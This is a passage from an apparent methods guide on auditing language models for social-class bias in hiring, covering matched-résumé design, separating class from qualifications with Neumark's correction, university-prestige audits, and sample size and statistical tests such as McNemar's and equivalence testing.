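
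This also fits the ordinary meaning of discrimination. If a recruiter rejects a Black applicant because they assume that a Black applicant must be poor, the applicant's race still caused the rejection. The method is only approximate, since it relies on the same assumption of additive effects. Models may also react differently to an explicit statement of race, as Shafiei and colleagues found. It is safest to report both the full 4-point gap and the adjusted one, and to explain what the adjustment removes.

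The objection is less serious for a test of class bias. If a model prefers a surgeon's son to a bus driver's son and both are clearly white, race can't explain the gap. But class may mean something different for Black applicants, so auditors should not assume that a result for white applicants holds for everyone.

### What anonymised résumés still reveal

*Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how much a résumé without a name reveals about ethnicity and gender. The researchers wrote one nameless résumé for each of 100 jobs advertised in Singapore, then added lists of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups. They made five versions of each résumé for every combination of ethnicity and gender, for a total of 4,000 versions plus the 100 originals.

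On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. They identified gender better as they received more clues. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.474 with only the languages listed, close to its score with no list. Its score rose to 0.774 when activities were added, 0.861 when volunteering was added, and 0.980 when hobbies were added.

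For ethnicity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with every item included and 0.130 with none, and it still scored high with languages alone. The researchers concluded that languages were the main clue. But they always removed languages last, so this test does not show what the model could infer from the other items alone. Many of those were clear signs of ethnicity, such as volunteering at a mosque. The models in Chen and Xiao's study usually identified ethnic background without language clues.

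The lists also affected decisions. Across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese men did best overall, while those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants tended to do worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons with the original résumé, the success rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

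Some of this difference might be due to class. One list for white men included a sailing club, and one for white women included dressage, while one for Malay men included motorcycle maintenance and car meetups. The researchers intended these items to signal ethnicity and gender, and did not measure perceived class. In their languages-only test of four models, the version with Chinese languages did best every time, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. Activities like sailing can't explain those gaps, but a model may also associate languages with class.

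An employer could also delete languages, activities and hobbies, but this would remove evidence of useful skills and leave other clues, such as schools and addresses. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, reports a broader criticism by the researchers Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, who argue that companies that claim to strip race and gender from hiring tools misunderstand them as separable traits, when they are systems of power that shape how a reader sees the whole applicant. This is a good reason to doubt claims of complete neutrality, but redaction can still help, since a model can't react to a list of languages it never sees. The employer should check what the model can still infer from the redacted résumés and whether its decisions still differ.

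A class audit that uses nameless résumés needs the same check. In Singapore, sailing was part of a profile meant to suggest a white man. If a model classifies the candidate as white or male more often with the sailing version of the Chicago résumé than with the bowling version, the auditor should choose another pair or add a name that makes race and gender clear.

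## Separating class from qualifications

Many signals of class are also partly qualifications, unlike race and gender. An elite university may have taught an applicant well. An unpaid internship is easier to take with family money, but it also gives experience. A team captain may have gone to a school with many teams, and may also have learned to lead people. If a model prefers applicants with these items on their résumés, the auditor has to work out whether it is responding to class or to skill.

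### Three reasons for the same gap

A model may score a résumé 5 points higher with an elite university than with an ordinary one for several reasons. It may treat the credential as evidence of skill, because the university teaches well or is hard to get into. It may also use class to infer abilities that the résumé doesn't show, for example by assuming that people from richer families write better. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Finally, it may favour higher-class applicants whatever their ability, which economists call taste discrimination when employers do it. A language model may not have tastes, so for a model the term can only mean that the gap remains despite evidence of skill.

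If two matched résumés differ only in the university, a gap in how the model treats them could reflect the credential, an inference about ability, or a preference for the class itself. Varying only the father's occupation rules out the credential, because both applicants have the same one, but leaves the other two explanations. To separate those, the auditor has to add evidence of ability to both résumés and see whether the gap shrinks.

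Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, note that American law forbids both statistical and taste discrimination against protected groups. A model that does either fails the standard of equal treatment, so guessing an applicant's qualifications from class is no excuse. The difference matters more for the remedy. An employer can reduce guessing by giving the model better evidence, such as the result of a work test, but that would do little about a preference for the class itself.

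### The Heckman and Siegelman critique

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that a matched pair can give misleading results even if the two résumés are equally good and employers think both groups are equally able on average. This happens if employers think unseen ability varies more in one group than the other.

Suppose an employer invites an applicant if résumé quality plus unseen ability exceeds 1. Unseen ability is normally distributed with an average of 0 in both classes, but the employer thinks it varies more among lower-class applicants, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 1 for higher-class applicants. The last column of the table adds real discrimination: the employer subtracts 0.5 from every lower-class applicant's total.

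| Résumé quality | Higher class | Lower class, no discrimination | Lower class, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 63% |

With a weak résumé, only applicants with unusually high unseen ability meet the employer's standard. Unseen ability varies more among lower-class applicants, so 25 percent of them meet it, compared with 16 percent of higher-class applicants. With a strong résumé, only applicants with unusually low unseen ability fail. Lower-class applicants are also more likely to have unusually low ability, so 75 percent of them meet the standard, compared with 84 percent of higher-class applicants. The gap reverses even though the employer dislikes neither group and applies the same standard to both.

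The last column shows the opposite error. An auditor who used only weak résumés would find invitation rates of 16 percent for both classes and miss the discrimination. Heckman (1998) wrote in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. He argued that the racial gaps in American audits of the time might simply reflect the quality level the researchers had chosen for their testers.

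### Neumark's correction

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, found a way to separate the penalty from the difference in spread. It requires résumés of at least two levels of quality. In the model above, the chance of an invitation is

Φ((q + γ − 1) ÷ σ),

where q is résumé quality, γ is the penalty (0 or a negative number), σ is the spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A larger spread makes résumé quality matter less, because unseen ability decides more of the cases. The auditor can therefore estimate the relative spread by comparing how strongly each group's invitations respond to quality.

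In the last column of the table, the lower-class rates of 16 and 63 percent correspond to −1 and 0.33 on the normal distribution, a rise of 1.33 from the weakest résumé to the strongest. The higher-class rates of 16 and 84 percent correspond to −1 and 1, a rise of 2. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives a relative spread of 1.5. Multiplying the lower-class values by 1.5 puts both groups on the same scale and gives −1.5 and 0.5. Each is 0.5 below the higher-class value. This difference is the penalty, which the raw rates don't show at quality 0. The same steps give a penalty of zero for the middle column.

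The method assumes that employers use a cut-off, that unseen ability is normally distributed, and that at least one qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived ability in both groups. That last assumption is doubtful for class, because an employer may give a poorer applicant more credit for the same grades. The auditor can partly check it by varying several qualifications. If only the spread of unseen ability differs between the groups, every qualification should matter less for the more varied group, and by the same proportion.

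Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, which suited it because they had used résumés of higher and lower quality. The estimated spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white ones, though none of these ratios differed significantly from 1. Without the difference in spread, the racial gap would have been 5 to 9 percentage points instead of 3, so the original experiment may have understated discrimination. But the correction made the estimate less precise, raising the standard error from about 0.6 points to about 4.

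Neumark and Rich later corrected ten field experiments on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The findings of the four housing studies held up. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the corrected estimates are less precise.

They also note that field experiments on class background did not collect the data the correction needs. Rivera and Tilcsik, for example, gave all their law firm applicants the same qualifications. One can still calculate how large a difference in spread would explain their result without any preference for the higher class. About 16 percent of firms invited the higher-class man, and about 1 percent invited the lower-class man. Under the same model, employers would have to think that unseen ability varied about 2.3 times as much among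 higher-class men as among lower-class men. The counts are too small for a precise figure, but that ratio is far above anything Neumark estimated for race, so a difference in spread is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is debatable whether unequal treatment that results from a difference in spread counts as discrimination. Neumark thinks it doesn't, because such treatment depends on the narrow range of résumés in the experiment and might not appear among an employer's real applicants. But someone whose real résumé falls in that range would still be treated differently because of their group. An auditor can largely avoid the dispute by using résumés that vary in quality as much as those of the employer's real applicants.

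### What changes with a language model

Employers usually reveal only whether they want an interview, but an auditor can ask a model for a score. Scores avoid much of the problem because, if unseen ability averages 0 in both groups, a difference in its spread alone doesn't change the average score. The problem returns when the employer applies a cut-off to the scores, which is another reason to report the gap at the cut-off.

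*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that numerical scores also generally distinguished better-qualified applicants more reliably than pass-or-fail answers did. The study tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using six forms of answer. The researchers also asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to check that the résumés differed in quality in the intended order. A class audit needs the same check, because it can't show how a model weighs class against skill if the model can't tell a strong résumé from a weak one.

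An auditor can also vary candidates' qualifications freely. For *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated candidates for 177 occupations with randomly chosen education, experience and skills, and had 29 models each make 70,800 choices between two candidates. To test for statistical discrimination, they compared candidates who had work experience with candidates who had none, whose résumés therefore also omitted general skills. If a model makes assumptions about a group when information is missing, the omissions should hurt some groups more than others.

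Wang and colleagues compared finished models with earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. The later training lowered the odds of selection by an extra 5 to 7 percent for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when the résumé showed no experience, though women and Black candidates still had an advantage overall. The study did not test class, and it stated each candidate's race, gender and disability outright, so a test with indirect signals might give different results. But the design would be easy to adapt by measuring the class gap with and without a work history.

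Some evidence suggests that models connect class with competence internally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small open models. They compared the models' internal activity for sentences by self-described experts and by beginners, and used the difference to measure each model's internal estimate of a person's competence. In a hiring task, pushing Gemma 2 9B's activity towards "beginner" cut its hiring rate from 78 to 53 percent.

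When users asked a work-related question and described themselves as "high income" or "low income", the label shifted this measure, though not always in favour of high-income users. In two of the models, differences between groups usually shrank once the user also named a relevant occupation, as would happen if the models were using the label to guess the user's competence. In Gemma 2 9B, the differences often grew. The hiring task varied only race and gender, so the study didn't test whether income labels change hiring decisions.

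### Audits of university prestige

Several recent audits have tested whether models favour prestigious universities. These audits are relevant to class because richer families send more of their children to these universities. But a prestigious degree is also a credential, and in some settings it is a weak indicator of class background.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten scientific papers that a leading journal had published. They attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known state universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses. Attributing a paper to a state university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, but the evidence for that increase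 is weak. The drop in the editor's scores appeared in all three fields of science and remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The researchers call this bias because the text was identical, which they take to mean that the affiliation told the model nothing about the paper. But a reviewer can't see everything that affects a paper's reliability, such as how carefully the laboratory worked, and might use the affiliation to guess. Identical text therefore doesn't rule out statistical discrimination.

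A second test suggests that such guesses can be wrong. The researchers used a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to generate 8,000 fictional CVs for the same authors. It gave permanent posts far more often to authors at prestigious universities, although such posts are more common at universities that do less research. This result comes from one model and doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini used the same association when it scored the papers.

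The prestige of an author's affiliation is a poor stand-in for class origin here, because the affiliation is the author's current employer, and a Harvard professor may have grown up poor. The result is better evidence about professional status than about class origin.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate prestige from country. Four models scored candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants from 0 to 10, with 1,440 requests in each experiment. The candidates came from a prestigious or a little-known university in a richer or a poorer country:

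| | Prestigious | Little known |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT: 7.76 | Framingham State: 7.47 |
| Latin America | UNAM, Mexico: 7.53 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

On average, prestige added 0.19 points and a university in the United States added 0.13. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters more, but the margins of error overlap so much that the opposite could easily be true. Most of the prestige effect comes from the American pair, where the gap was 0.29 points, compared with 0.08 for the Latin American pair.

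The American pair comes closest to testing class, since both universities are in Massachusetts. Even so, a model might reasonably treat an MIT degree as a sign of better selection and training. A degree from Guayaquil probably indicates the applicant's country more than their class.

Another of their experiments added evidence of skill by giving the candidate a paper in either *Nature*, a highly prestigious journal, or a little-known one. With the little-known journal, MIT candidates scored 0.53 points higher than Guayaquil candidates. With *Nature*, the gap was only 0.15. This fits statistical discrimination, in which the university matters less when there is other strong evidence of ability. But MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper scored close to 8, and the models may rarely give scores much higher than that. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could have shrunk just because MIT candidates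 had little room to improve.

The same data show why an auditor should look at the spread of scores as well as the average. Llama 3.1 8B's scores for a candidate with an English name had a standard deviation of about 0.6 with MIT and 0.9 with Guayaquil. The paper reports that scores were consistently more variable for Guayaquil candidates, but its figures show this for only two of the four models. For those two models, the gap in selection rates could depend heavily on the employer's cut-off score.

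The largest of these audits, *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* (2026), used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The researchers varied candidates' gender, grades and university prestige in combination, and had several models select and rank the candidates for each job. High grades and an elite degree both helped women less than men (interactions of −0.113 and −0.066, respectively). Women with high grades had 35 percent lower odds of selection than comparable men. The conference abstract doesn't give the overall benefit of an elite degree, so it is unclear what share of it women lost.

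That share matters because, by Neumark's argument, if the models' judgments of women were only noisier, grades and prestige would both count for less by the same proportion. If the proportions differ, noise alone can't explain the result. The pattern also resembles the one at American law firms, where signs of privilege helped only men. But Chinese universities admit students mainly by examination, so an elite Chinese degree is partly a test result. The experiment crossed prestige with university grades but not with family background, so it can't show how much of the prestige premium is due to class.

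### A procedure for separating class from skill

Before running the test, the auditor should sort the signals by their relevance to the particular job, preferably with help from people who do that job. Sailing, for example, is irrelevant to most office work but relevant to selling yachts.

| Relevance to the job | Examples for an office job | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Father's occupation, surname, sailing or bowling | Class affects the score, through a guess or a preference |
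| Arguable | Elite university, unpaid internship, team captaincy | Unclear without further tests |
| Relevant | Grades, work experience, professional licence | Usually a legitimate response to skill |

The auditor should test each kind of difference between applicants separately. If one applicant has a surgeon for a father, an elite degree and better grades, the auditor can't tell which of these affected the result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* avoided this problem in a test that varied only languages.

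For an arguable signal, it helps to cross the credential with a clearer sign of class origin. Suppose a model gives these scores out of 100:

| | Surgeon's child | Bus driver's child |
|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 80 | 77 |
| Ordinary university | 74 | 71 |

The elite university adds 6 points for both applicants, and the father's occupation adds 3 points at both universities. The 3 points are a class effect. The 6 points are probably mostly the value of the credential, since the university provides less information about class when the father's occupation is already given. If the elite university added 6 points for the surgeon's child and only 2 for the bus driver's child, the model would be scoring the same credential differently by class, which is hard to justify as a response to skill.

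Whether the credential deserves 6 points is a separate question, which the auditor can answer only with data on how well graduates of each university do the job.

The last step is to add evidence of skill to both versions. It should concern whatever the model is likely to be guessing at. If sailing suggests polish, for example, a reference that describes the applicant's work with clients is more useful than a mathematics grade. The auditor should try weak evidence as well as strong, because strong evidence can also shrink a gap by pushing both scores towards the top of the scale. Suppose the sailing version of a résumé starts out 4 points ahead of the bowling version. The three explanations predict roughly these gaps:

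| Evidence added to both versions | Model was guessing at ability | Scores hit a ceiling | Model prefers the class itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Excellent result in a work test | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Poor result in a work test | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A model may do more than one of these things, so real results will be less tidy. A gap that persists doesn't prove a preference, because the model may be inferring something the new evidence doesn't cover. Neumark and Rich describe a Canadian experiment in which the economist Philip Oreopoulos added information that should have reassured employers about immigrants' English. In many cases the gap didn't shrink as statistical discrimination would predict, even though employers told him in a survey that they used names as a sign of language problems. An auditor who finds a persistent gap should therefore try several kinds of evidence before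 concluding that the model is responding to class itself.

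## How many cases are needed and how to analyse them

The number of cases an audit needs depends mainly on the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. Detecting a 1-point gap in invitation rates takes about nine times as many matched pairs as detecting a 3-point gap. Variety among the cases also matters, because an auditor can learn less from a million answers about the same 50 résumés than from one answer about each of 100 résumés.

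Every calculation below uses a conventional significance level and power. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the chance of finding a gap when there is none. The power, usually 80 percent, is the chance of detecting a gap equal to the smallest difference of concern, so one audit in five would miss such a gap. An auditor of a medical model might reasonably want 90 percent power, which takes about a third more cases.

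### Sample size for scores

When a model gives scores, the auditor subtracts the lower-class version's score from the higher-class version's for each base profile, then averages the differences. The number of pairs needed is

n = 7.85 × (s ÷ d)²,

where d is the smallest difference of concern and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution, for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale and the limit is 1 point, the audit needs 785 pairs. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 20 points, an unpaired comparison would need about 6,280 résumés in each group. Pairing removes the differences in quality between résumés, which are usually much larger than any effect of class.

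Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, but it works just as well for one model and two versions of a résumé. It also shows how much repeated requests help. The variance of the paired differences has two parts:

s² = ω² + (σ<sub>H</sub>² + σ<sub>L</sub>²) ÷ K.

Here ω² is how much the class gap really varies from one profile to another, σ<sub>H</sub>² and σ<sub>L</sub>² are the random variation in the model's answers to the higher- and lower-class versions, and K is the number of times the auditor submits each version. Repeats reduce only the random part. Suppose ω² is 40 and each random part is 30, so that s² is 100 with a single request:

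| Requests per version | Pairs needed for a 1-point gap | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 3 | 471 | 2,826 |
| 10 | 361 | 7,220 |

The study would need at least 314 pairs however many times each one is repeated. Repeats are worthwhile when good base profiles are hard to write and requests are cheap, but additional repeats soon add little.

The number of cases needed is sensitive to the correlation between the paired scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 727 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Miller gives 969, which would be correct for a correlation of one third.

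Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, a model always gives its likelier answer, which can exaggerate or hide a gap between the two versions of a résumé. If the model would otherwise invite the higher-class version 52 percent of the time and the lower-class version 48 percent, it would always invite the first and never the second, turning a 4-point gap into a 100-point one. If the chances were 95 and 65 percent, it would always invite both, and the 30-point gap would disappear. When the tool gives a one-word answer without reasoning first, and the provider reveals the probability of each word, the auditor can use the probability of "yes" as a score. This removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

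### Sample size for yes-or-no decisions

A pair in which the model invites both versions, or neither, reveals nothing about which one it prefers. All the information comes from split pairs, in which it invites only one. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a widely used statistics package, gives a formula that amounts to

n = [(1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)) ÷ d]²,

where q is the proportion of pairs that split and d is the gap, also as a proportion.

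Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 3-point gap and expects 10 percent of pairs to split, with 6.5 percent favouring the higher-class version and 3.5 percent favouring the lower-class one. With q = 0.10 and d = 0.03, the formula gives about 870 pairs, or 1,740 résumés. If the invitation rates are 14.5 and 11.5 percent, an unpaired test would need about 1,970 résumés in each group, or 3,940 in total. If the rates were close to 50 percent, the unpaired test would need about 4,360 per group, while the paired test would still need about 870 pairs if 10 percent still split.

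| Pairs that split | 1-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 | 630 |

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, warn that power calculations for matched tests of this kind are not straightforward. One difficulty is that nobody knows the share of split pairs in advance. Researchers who study employers have to guess it from earlier experiments, but someone testing a model can run a small trial first. If 10 of 100 pairs split in the trial, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent, and the full study could need from 430 to 1,570 pairs. Planning for 1,570 is safer.

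Very strict limits are hard to test, even with a model, because they require so many pairs. The limit of a tenth of a percentage point suggested earlier for advice about chest pain would take about 78,500 pairs, even if the two versions got different answers in only 1 percent of them.

### Why a million answers can be a small sample

These formulas assume that each pair is independent of the others, but repeated answers about one profile are not independent. If a model favours the sailing version of a particular résumé on one request, it will probably do so again on the next.

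The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to prompts built from shared templates:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of results from each profile and ρ is the correlation between results from the same profile. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

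Suppose an auditor writes 50 matched pairs and runs each 40 times, and the correlation is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.6 = 24.4, so the 2,000 results are worth about 82 independent ones. Running each pair 20,000 times would produce a million results, worth about 83. The same 2,000 results are worth much more if they come from more profiles:

| Base profiles | Runs of each | Effective sample size |
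|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 82 |
| 200 | 10 | 312 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Even a weak correlation between answers to the same prompt matters when each prompt has many answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analyses 8,830 answers, about 25 per prompt. If the correlation were only 0.2, these would provide as much information as about 1,500 independent answers. *AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's judgments, treats 8,387 bias scores as an effective sample of 870. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

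In a matched-pair audit, the correlation that matters is between the paired differences, not between the answers themselves. A model may invite candidates with a strong résumé every time without consistently preferring one class. In their audit of racial bias, for example, Gao and colleagues tested four pairs of candidates for each job posting. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they report a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points after allowing for this grouping, and ignoring it gives practically the same interval. The posting probably affected how often the model invited anyone but not which name it preferred. An auditor can't assume the same will hold elsewhere, so the trial run should measure the correlation as well as the share of split pairs.

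### Names, signals and wordings are samples too

Thousands of résumés don't help if they all carry the same few signals. Suppose the true class gap varies between signals with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over five signals then has a standard error of at least 3 ÷ √5 = 1.3 points, however many résumés the auditor tests. The margin of error is about 3.7 points with five signals and would fall to about 1.4 with 20.

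Changing the cue for a group can reverse the direction of the measured bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports this result from an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. More prompts with the same cue would not have revealed the reversal.

Whether an auditor has to allow for this variation depends on the claim. An audit that tests sailing against bowling can make a precise claim about those two hobbies, but a claim about upper-class hobbies in general needs a wider interval and preferably more hobbies. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction for tests of ability. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the second estimate is less certain.

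Job advertisements, first names and prompt wordings raise the same issue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, but used only 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, along with 40 names. They acknowledge that their conclusions rest on few profiles. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each profile and each name in turn, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. No single profile or name therefore drove the results, but a different set of profiles might still have given different ones.

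### Analysing answers that come in groups

The simplest correct analysis is to average the paired differences for each base profile, then treat each average as one observation. With 50 profiles there are 50 observations, however many requests produced them. This gives a valid margin of error for profiles like those tested.

Clustered standard errors serve much the same purpose but keep the individual results. They allow results from one profile to be correlated, and widen the interval accordingly. Gaebler and colleagues used them for their Texas teaching applications, grouping the synthetic versions by the real application behind them so that eight versions of one teacher's application did not count as eight independent teachers. Another method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole profiles at random from the data, recalculates the gap each time, and uses the spread of the results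 as the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes it. Both methods become unreliable with few profiles, and a dozen is too few without further adjustment.

When several things vary at once, a mixed model can allow for all of them. For a class audit with numerical scores, it might be

score = α + (β + b<sub>profile</sub> + b<sub>signal</sub>) × class + u<sub>profile</sub> + u<sub>name</sub> + error,

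where class is 1 for the higher-class version and 0 for the lower-class one. The average class gap is β. The u terms allow some profiles and names to score higher than others, and the b terms allow the class gap itself to vary between profiles and signals. Leaving out the b terms is a common mistake. The model then assumes that class matters equally everywhere, and the interval for β may be too narrow. For yes-or-no decisions, the same terms predict the log-odds of an invitation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also use such models to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each source, which helps to show whether a future audit needs more profiles or more repeats.

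Sample size formulas become awkward in designs like this. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, suggests simulation instead. The auditor generates data with a gap of the size that matters and realistic variation between profiles, signals and answers, then runs the planned analysis on them. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the analysis would detect the gap. If it does so 640 times, the power is 64 percent and the design needs more cases.

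Mixed models can also fail. Vohra and Ravikiran report that in an earlier version of their analysis, the model attributed too much of the variation to names and produced an interval five times as wide from four times as much data. They switched to one simpler method for all the samples, and the interval then narrowed as the data grew. An auditor should state in advance which method to use if the preferred one fails, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the more convenient result.

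Statistical methods cannot make up for an unbalanced design, so every profile in a class audit should appear equally often with each class signal, including in any subset analysed separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of the hiring test, Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-named ones. In that subset, Black names had accidentally been paired with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 at baseline, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

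### An example with 1,000 pairs

In the firm's test described earlier, the model invited 300 of 1,000 higher-class versions and 250 of the matching lower-class ones. Suppose it invited both versions in 170 pairs, only the higher-class version in 130, only the lower-class version in 80, and neither in 620.

McNemar's test uses only the 210 split pairs. If the model had no preference, each would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

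(130 − 80)² ÷ (130 + 80) = 2,500 ÷ 210 = 11.9.

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur 5 percent of the time, and a value of 11.9 or higher about six times in 10,000. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the gap is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 points. Its standard error is

√(210 − 50² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0144,

or 1.44 points, so the 95 percent interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.44, or about 2.2 to 7.8 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 1.99 points and an interval of 1.1 to 8.9.

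The same totals with fewer split pairs would give a more precise result:

| Only higher-class invited | Only lower-class invited | McNemar's statistic | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 35.7 | 3.4 to 6.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 2.6 to 7.4 points |
| 130 | 80 | 11.9 | 2.2 to 7.8 points |

If the firm had set its limit at 1 point, it could conclude that the model's gap exceeds that limit, because the whole interval lies above 1. If it had chosen the 6-point limit derived from the four-fifths rule, the result would be inconclusive, because the estimate of 5 points is below that limit but the true gap could be above it.

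These figures assume 1,000 separate base profiles. If the firm had used 100 profiles with ten different signals each, and the paired differences had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The standard error would grow by a factor of √1.9, to 1.99 points, which would cancel all the precision gained from pairing. The interval would widen to 1.1 to 8.9 points.

An audit that includes the blind version has three decisions for each profile. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three decisions, and the auditor can then compare the versions two at a time.

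### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result does not show that a model is unbiased. Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs, and the model favours the higher-class version in 6 and the lower-class version in 4. The gap of 2 percentage points is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 8 points, so a model with a serious bias could easily produce this result.

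To show that a gap is acceptably small, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is at least as large as the smallest difference of concern and checks whether the data rule that out. The usual method sets this difference as a limit in each direction and runs two tests, one for a gap favouring the higher class and one for a gap favouring the lower class. Both tests rule out a gap of concern when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error at one end.

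Vohra and Ravikiran used this method on their hiring ratings. They set a margin of 0.090 points on a five-point scale, matching a gap that an earlier study had reported. Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, and the upper end of the 90 percent interval was 0.084, just inside the margin. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the gap was also significantly different from zero before correction for multiple testing. These findings are compatible because a gap can be real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

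They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not reliably detect a bias that small from the rankings. A class audit could run the same test by subtracting a point from the scores of randomly selected lower-class résumés and checking whether the analysis detects the change.

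An equivalence test often needs more data than an ordinary test. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the two résumés get different decisions in 10 percent of pairs. If the true gap is zero, the test needs about 950 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. If the true gap is 1.5 points, it needs about 2,700, because the estimate must be precise enough to distinguish 1.5 from 3. With a 1-point margin and no true gap, it needs about 8,560.

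Auditors sometimes state the margin in standard deviations, which is ambiguous in a paired test. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across résumés, but the paired differences have a standard deviation of only 5 because the two versions of a résumé usually get similar scores. A margin of 0.10 standard deviations is then 1.5 points on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, so a model with a gap of 1 point could pass on the first scale but should not pass on the second.

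The definition also determines how much data the test needs. If the margin is 0.10 standard deviations of the paired differences, a model needs at least about 271 pairs to pass, unless its estimated interval happens to be unusually narrow. With fewer pairs, even an observed gap of zero has a 90 percent interval wider than ±0.10. The Chilean surname study by Abdullah X had 192 pairs per model and a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, so the models that passed must have done so using the standard deviation of the scores. Stating the margin in points or percentage points is clearer, and the firm will also experience the effects in those units.

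### Comparing the gap between groups

If half the pairs have men's names and half have women's, detecting a difference between the men's and women's class gaps takes four times as many pairs as detecting an average class gap of the same size. Each group's gap is less precise than the average gap because it comes from only half the pairs, and the difference between the two gaps combines both errors. The standard error of that difference is therefore twice that of the average gap.

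If 10 percent of pairs split, 870 pairs can detect an average gap of 3 points, but detecting a 3-point difference between men's and women's gaps takes about 3,480. In the invented factorial audit described earlier, the class gap was 7 points for men and 1 point for women, and detecting that 6-point difference would take about 870 pairs in total. The class gap in the same audit was only 1 point larger for white applicants than for Black applicants, and confirming that difference would take more than 31,000 pairs. A difference as extreme as the one at American law firms can show up in 22 callbacks, but auditors shouldn't plan on finding a difference that large.

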